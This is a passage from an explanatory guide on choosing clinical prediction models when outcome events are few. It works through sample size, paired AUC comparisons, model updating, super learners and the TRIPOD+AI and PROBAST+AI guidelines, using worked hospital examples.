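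| Shape of the signal | Effects that mostly add up | Strong interactions or sudden changes in risk |
| Pretrained model | None, or one trained on unrelated data | One trained on similar data |
| Output | An accurate risk | A ranking only |
| Patients for testing | Too few to detect a realistic difference | Enough to detect it |

The number of events matters most because it limits how much researchers can estimate and how well they can test it. *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) uses it to calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of patients or five times the size of the smaller outcome group, whichever is less. For the running example, this gives 5 × 30 = 150. The formula is a rule of thumb, but it fits the earlier arithmetic. With the 30 events and only 120 of the other patients, the standard error of a difference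 between the groups would be 0.20σ, only slightly more than the 0.19σ with all 270.

Even in small samples, the best model can depend on the shape of the signal. *Beyond Cox Models* (2025) compared methods for predicting the time until an event on simulated data. The standard method, Cox regression, assumes that each predictor multiplies the event rate by the same factor at all times. When this assumption held and the effects were linear, Cox models performed best, and their performance had already levelled off at 300 samples. When the effects were non-linear, boosted trees overtook Cox models at 600 samples and two neural networks did so at 1,200. When the multiplying factor changed over time, one neural network was best at every sample size, though at 300 samples Cox models still beat two of the flexible methods. A hospital with few patients can rarely detect non-linear or time-varying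 effects in its own data, so it needs a medical reason to expect them.

With a suitable pretrained model, the hospital has fewer parameters to estimate, so an image model can be feasible with far fewer events than the table suggests.

The choice also depends on how the model will be used. In the earlier example with ten predictors, 431 patients were enough to rank patients well, but accurate risk estimates took 3,515. A ranking is enough to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, but a doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk needs accurate estimates. In two health surveys analysed in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, neural networks ranked people about as well as other methods, but their balanced accuracy fell sharply once a threshold turned the scores into yes-or-no answers.

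### Telling two models apart with 30 events

Suppose the researchers in the running example want to choose between ridge regression and boosted trees by comparing their cross-validated AUCs. If the true AUC is 0.75, each measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, but models for the same problem often differ by only 0.02.

A paired comparison helps. The researchers test both models on the same patients and analyse the difference between the two AUCs. A sample that happens to contain easy patients raises both, so much of the luck cancels out. If the two measured AUCs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

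SE × √(2(1 − ρ)).

Researchers can estimate it by drawing bootstrap samples of the patients and calculating both models' AUCs in each. The table assumes that one model's true AUC is 0.02 higher than the other's.

| Correlation between the measured AUCs | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better model scores higher | Chance of a statistically significant result | Events needed for an 80% chance of significance |
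|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate groups of patients) | 0.075 | 60% | 5% | 3,300 |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 72% | 9% | 660 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 80% | 13% | 330 |
| 0.95 | 0.017 | 88% | 22% | 170 |

Pairing reduces the number of events needed by a factor of five to twenty, but 30 events is still far too few. The correlation is likely to be lowest when the two methods work very differently, which is when researchers most want to compare them. The calculation also treats the two fitted models as fixed, but a different 300 patients would have produced different models, perhaps with the opposite ranking.

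*Interpretable Modelling of a Streptococcal Exposure–Associated Neuropsychiatric Profile in a Pediatric Cohort* compares models using data from 96 children, with 24 events. Boosted trees had the highest test AUC with all the predictors, and logistic regression gave the most stable results with fewer predictors. The test set had 29 children and seven events. At that size, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.12, so neither result is a reason to prefer one method. The paper also includes a caution about interpreting the differences.

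With 30 events, then, researchers have to choose the kind of model mainly on evidence from other datasets.

### Proposed rules for choosing

A common rule is to start with logistic regression, preferably penalised, and adopt a flexible model only if it does clearly better. *Large registries, rare outcomes and neutral/inconclusive machine learning results*, a paper on abdominal wall surgery, takes this position. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, likewise recommend always including logistic regression as a reference and the average risk as a minimum standard.

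The review by Christodoulou and colleagues provides the best support for this rule. It found no average difference in AUC across 145 fair comparisons. Small studies often report the same thing but add little evidence. In *Clinically Significant ISUP Upgrading in the Multiparametric MRI Era*, a study of 96 men with prostate cancer, logistic regression with predictors chosen in advance had better discrimination, calibration and net benefit than more complex models, but with so few patients, this result could easily be due to chance.

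Pavlou and colleagues note that regression can include curved effects and interactions. If boosted trees beat a regression with only straight-line effects, researchers should try adding a few curved effects before giving up on regression.

Researchers also treat the sample size calculated for regression as a minimum for flexible models, as Tsegaye and colleagues did. This minimum is more useful for ruling models out than for approving them. The running example has far fewer patients than its minimum of 2,410, too few to train a network from scratch. But a hospital with 2,500 patients might still not have enough for a network.

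Another rule is to reduce the number of predictors before looking at the outcomes. Phillips and colleagues allow researchers to drop predictors that experts consider irrelevant or that hardly vary between patients. Researchers can also keep one of two highly correlated predictors, or combine a group of them into a single score. These steps don't add to overfitting because they don't use the outcomes. Any selection that uses the outcomes should be done inside cross-validation.

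The last rule is to update an existing model before building a new one. A rough calculation shows how much this and the choice of predictors can matter. In the running example, the real signal in all 20 predictors adds about 22 points to the likelihood ratio statistic in 300 patients. Each coefficient estimated from the data subtracts about one point in 300 new patients. The table shows how much of the signal remains under different strategies, where 0% is no better than predicting the average risk for everyone. The shares of signal in the predictors and in the existing model are assumptions.

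| Strategy | Signal that remains in new patients |
|---|---|
| All 20 predictors, no penalty | 9% |
| All 20 predictors, ideal amount of shrinkage | 52% |
| Five predictors chosen in advance that hold 80% of the signal | 57% |
| Five predictors chosen in advance that hold 25% of the signal | 2% |
| Existing model that holds 60% of the signal, intercept updated | 60% |
| The same model, intercept and slope updated | 55% |
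| The same model, intercept updated and one new marker added that holds another 10% | 65% |

Choosing five predictors in advance works well if doctors know which ones matter, but is almost useless if they choose no better than chance. When nobody knows which predictors matter, keeping all 20 with a strong penalty is safer. In practice, the penalized model would keep less than 52%, because researchers have to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same 30 events.

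An existing model can do better than either option, even if it misses a large part of the signal, because researchers at the hospital estimate almost nothing. To add a marker, they fit logit(risk) = a + LP + c × marker, where LP is the logit of the existing model's predicted risk, and estimate only a and c. In the Vietnamese heart failure study, an existing score gave more accurate risks than all six new models, although SMOTE had distorted the new models' risks.

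Updating an old model has no advantage if the model predicts a different outcome, needs measurements that the hospital does not make, or relies on a shortcut. Researchers should check for these problems before they update the model.

### One flexible method for every sample size

Wilson argues that a small dataset is no reason to choose a simpler model, because a flexible model with a strong enough preference for simple solutions suits a training set of any size. The evidence is Wilson's polynomial experiment, where it was fairly obvious which solutions should count as simple, but this is not obvious for a model with 20 predictors of a surgical complication.

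The results of tabular foundation models in Ebrahim's simulations are probably the best practical support for Wilson's position. They are a good reason to consider such a model for a dataset of 300 patients, but the dataset still needs enough outcome events.

Another way to avoid choosing is to combine many models. The super learner, a method from 2007 that builds on earlier work on "stacking", does this by cross-validation:

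1. Divide the patients into groups. Fit every candidate method on all the groups but one, and predict the risks in the group left out. Repeat this for each group.
2. Find the weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of these predictions best fits the outcomes.
3. Refit every method on all the patients, and combine their predictions using those weights.

A simpler version, the discrete super learner, gives all the weight to the method with the best cross-validated result. Phillips and colleagues recommend including the weighted combination among the candidates. They also say that adding a poor method does no harm, because it will receive a weight of zero.

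The theory behind this claim concerns large samples. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) describes a guarantee that the expected excess error of the selected combination is close to that of the best one available, plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of patients. With 300 patients, (log n)/n is 0.019, and with 20,000 it is 0.0005. The guarantee does not specify the constant that multiplies this number, but if it were 1, the remainder at 300 patients would be about three times the 0.0065 reduction in squared error that perfect knowledge of the three groups' risks could achieve.

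Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez tried the method on 700 simulated patients, about 14% of whom had a cardiovascular event, with nine predictors and 20 candidate models. The true risks included interactions and a curved effect of age, patterns that the flexible methods could capture. They measured performance by the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Method | Cross-validated result |
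|---|---|
| Super learner (weighted or discrete) | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, with or without a penalty | 0.35 |
| Random forest, default settings | 0.37 |
| Average risk for everyone | 0.39 |
| Boosted trees, default settings | 0.44 |
| Neural network | infinite |

The network's result was infinite because it gave some patients a risk of exactly 0 or 1 and was wrong. The super learner avoided these failures but only matched logistic regression. Its weights were also unstable: across ten training sets that shared most of their patients, the weight on plain logistic regression ranged from 0 to 0.75. Some of this weight probably shifted to the penalised version, which gives similar predictions. On 300 other patients, the super learner's AUC was 0.716 (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.799).

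That example had about 98 events. The running example has only 30, few enough that a poor method can easily get a large weight by luck. The documentation for *concrete* (2023), a survival analysis program, advises using fewer candidates, with penalties or selection of predictors, when there are few patients relative to predictors. Phillips and colleagues advise that with a small effective sample size, the candidates should mostly be structured methods such as the lasso and shallow trees, and that all but the simplest neural networks are less suitable. A super learner built this way for 300 patients would be mostly penalised regression, so the two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to.

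### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

Two guidelines cover these decisions without favouring any kind of model. TRIPOD+AI sets out what researchers should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge how well the researchers did the work. Both are based on expert surveys and consensus meetings rather than experiments.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items. Researchers who follow them:

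- refer to existing models and explain why they are developing or testing one;
- describe how they chose the initial predictors, including any selection before modelling;
- justify the sample size, and give the number of patients and events in each analysis;
- name each type of model they built, with the reason for it, every building step and any tuning;
- explain any method used against class imbalance and any recalibration afterwards;
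- report any updating, with the updated model and its performance;
- provide the full model, so that others can test it.

A team that tries five methods should therefore explain all five, which makes it harder to hide a search for the best result. The checklist does not tell researchers how to build a model, so a report on a badly built model can satisfy every item. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely a study reports these items.

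PROBAST+AI is the tool for judging quality. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, divide its 34 questions into 16 about developing a model and 18 about testing it. On development, assessors ask whether the sample size was reasonable, whether the researchers took steps against overfitting, and whether they recalibrated after any rebalancing. On testing, they ask whether the researchers:

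- used more than the apparent performance;
- tested on data with the original class ratio;
- avoided leakage;
- repeated every modelling step in each round of resampling;
- measured calibration and usefulness as well as discrimination.

A single "no" does not automatically condemn a study, since assessors weigh the answers together.

Moons and colleagues separate three faults that people often confuse: a poor model, a biased estimate of its performance, and an imprecise estimate. Suppose the hospital in the running example fits all 20 predictors without a penalty and then tests the model with a careful bootstrap. The model is poor because it had too few events. The estimate of its performance may have a low risk of bias because of the careful bootstrap, but it is still imprecise, with a standard error of 0.05. Better testing can reduce the bias, but only more patients can fix the other two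 faults.

### The running example: 30 events and 20 predictors

The hospital should first look for an existing model of the same complication that uses measurements the hospital already makes. If it finds one, it should test the model on its 300 patients, rule out a faulty device or a difference in definitions, and then update only the intercept. With 30 events, the updated odds could still be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5, and the hospital should tell the doctors who use them.

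If no such model exists, the hospital should not build one for use in patient care. It can fit a pilot model by ridge regression, with about five predictors that doctors choose without seeing the outcomes, or with all 20 if they have no basis for choosing. A tabular foundation model is a reasonable second candidate. The researchers should name both in advance, test them with nested cross-validation and report both results, because 30 events are too few to tell which is better.

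Even a model whose predicted risks were all correct would be hard to prove useful here. At a treatment threshold of 10%, its net benefit would be 0.04, with a 95% range of about 0.01 to 0.07. The pilot model will be worse, and its main use is for planning a larger study.

### 300 scans of a rare tumour

Suppose a hospital has one scan from each of 300 patients with a rare tumour, and 100 of the tumours are high-grade. The researchers want to predict the grade from the scan. This dataset has more than three times as many events as the running example, and its input is an image. By the formula for limiting overfitting, 300 patients are enough to fit about four coefficients if the signal is weak, and perhaps ten if the grade is easy to see and the AUC is near 0.87.

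Training a network from scratch would mean estimating millions of weights from a small dataset, so the choice of model depends on whether a suitable pretrained network exists. The best choice is a network trained on the same kind of scan, with its weights frozen and a heavily penalised regression fitted to its features. Researchers should compare this model with a regression on three or four facts that a radiologist can record, such as the tumour's size and position and the patient's age. If the two perform about equally well, the simpler model is preferable because other hospitals can check and use it more easily.

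Fine-tuning part of the network is worth trying only if the important sign is small enough for the frozen features to miss. The researchers should keep all 300 patients for development and use nested cross-validation. At an AUC of 0.80, the standard error would be about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a useful model from a useless one but too large to choose between similar networks. They should also check whether the scanner that made each image can be predicted from the features, and whether grade differs between scanners.

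Testing at another hospital is essential before anyone relies on a model's predictions. Zhao (2026), in *Critical considerations for the use of deep learning models*, criticises a network trained on ultrasound images from 371 patients to predict whether breast cancer in the lymph nodes would disappear after drug treatment. The training data came from northern and southern hospitals, but all three hospitals used for external testing were in the south. Zhao also suggests that 371 patients may be too few but gives no calculation. Judging that would also require knowing the number of events and how much of the network the researchers trained on those patients.

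If the task were to predict survival instead of grade, the signal would probably be much weaker. With the same number of events, the researchers should start with age, stage and other known predictors, and add the scan only if it improves the predictions.

### 20,000 ECGs

Suppose a hospital wants to use 20,000 ECGs to predict atrial fibrillation within five years. If its patients resemble those in Trieste, 2,500 of the recordings will be from people who later develop the disease. But people in Trieste had an average of 2.2 recordings each, so 20,000 recordings would come from about 8,900 people, of whom perhaps 1,100 develop the disease. Phillips and colleagues count people rather than recordings in such cases, which gives an effective sample size of about 5,500.

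This is more than enough data for a regression on a dozen ECG measurements with age and sex. It is also more than the roughly 10,000 recordings at which the network in Trieste began to outperform the simpler models. But the conditions there favoured the network, so the hospital can't assume that a network will outperform simpler models on its own data.

This dataset is large enough to compare the models directly. The researchers should build a penalised regression and boosted trees on the measurements, and a network on the raw signal, and include age and sex in all three. The network should start from weights pretrained on other ECGs if suitable ones are available. Each person's recordings have to stay in one group during cross-validation. With 1,100 events and a correlation of 0.8 between two models' AUC estimates, the standard error of the paired difference in AUC is about 0.006, so a gap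 of 0.02 would be clear. If the researchers test on only a single quarter of the people, the standard error is about 0.011, and the same gap could be due to chance.

The hospital should choose the network if it is clearly better and its predicted risks are well calibrated. Otherwise, it should choose the regression or the boosted trees. A super learner is also reasonable with this many events, especially if the network and the regression make different mistakes. The researchers need to test whichever model they choose on later patients and at another hospital.

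### When to collect more data instead

A hospital should not build a model if it has too few events for even a handful of well-chosen predictors and no existing or pretrained model to start from. It also should not build one if it could not test whether using the model would help patients. If no decision depends on the model, it isn't worth building at any sample size.

Sometimes the problem is the quality of the records rather than their number. In *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist that sorts datasets into four classes: not ready, exploratory only, ready with important limitations, and ready for model development. Its criteria include how doctors defined the outcome, why values are missing, and whether each predictor was available at the moment of prediction. For example, a diagnosis code that staff complete after discharge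 cannot help predict what happens during the stay. Adding records with the same fault would make the results more precise without correcting the error. The checklist draws on the literature and the team's own expertise, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better models.

In the running example, the best way to get more data is to pool data with other hospitals. About eight hospitals of the same size would supply the 2,410 patients needed for 20 predictors. If one hospital took three years to collect its 300 patients, it would need about 24 years to collect that many alone. Four hospitals would supply about 1,200 patients, enough for an 80% chance of an acceptable calibration slope with five predictors, if those five alone reach an AUC of 0.75. Pooled data would also show how much the risks vary between hospitals.

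The hospitals should agree on definitions and measurements first, and record everything that the best existing models need. They should also fix the number of patients in advance. If they check the AUC after every new batch and stop when it looks good, they will tend to stop when it is high by chance.
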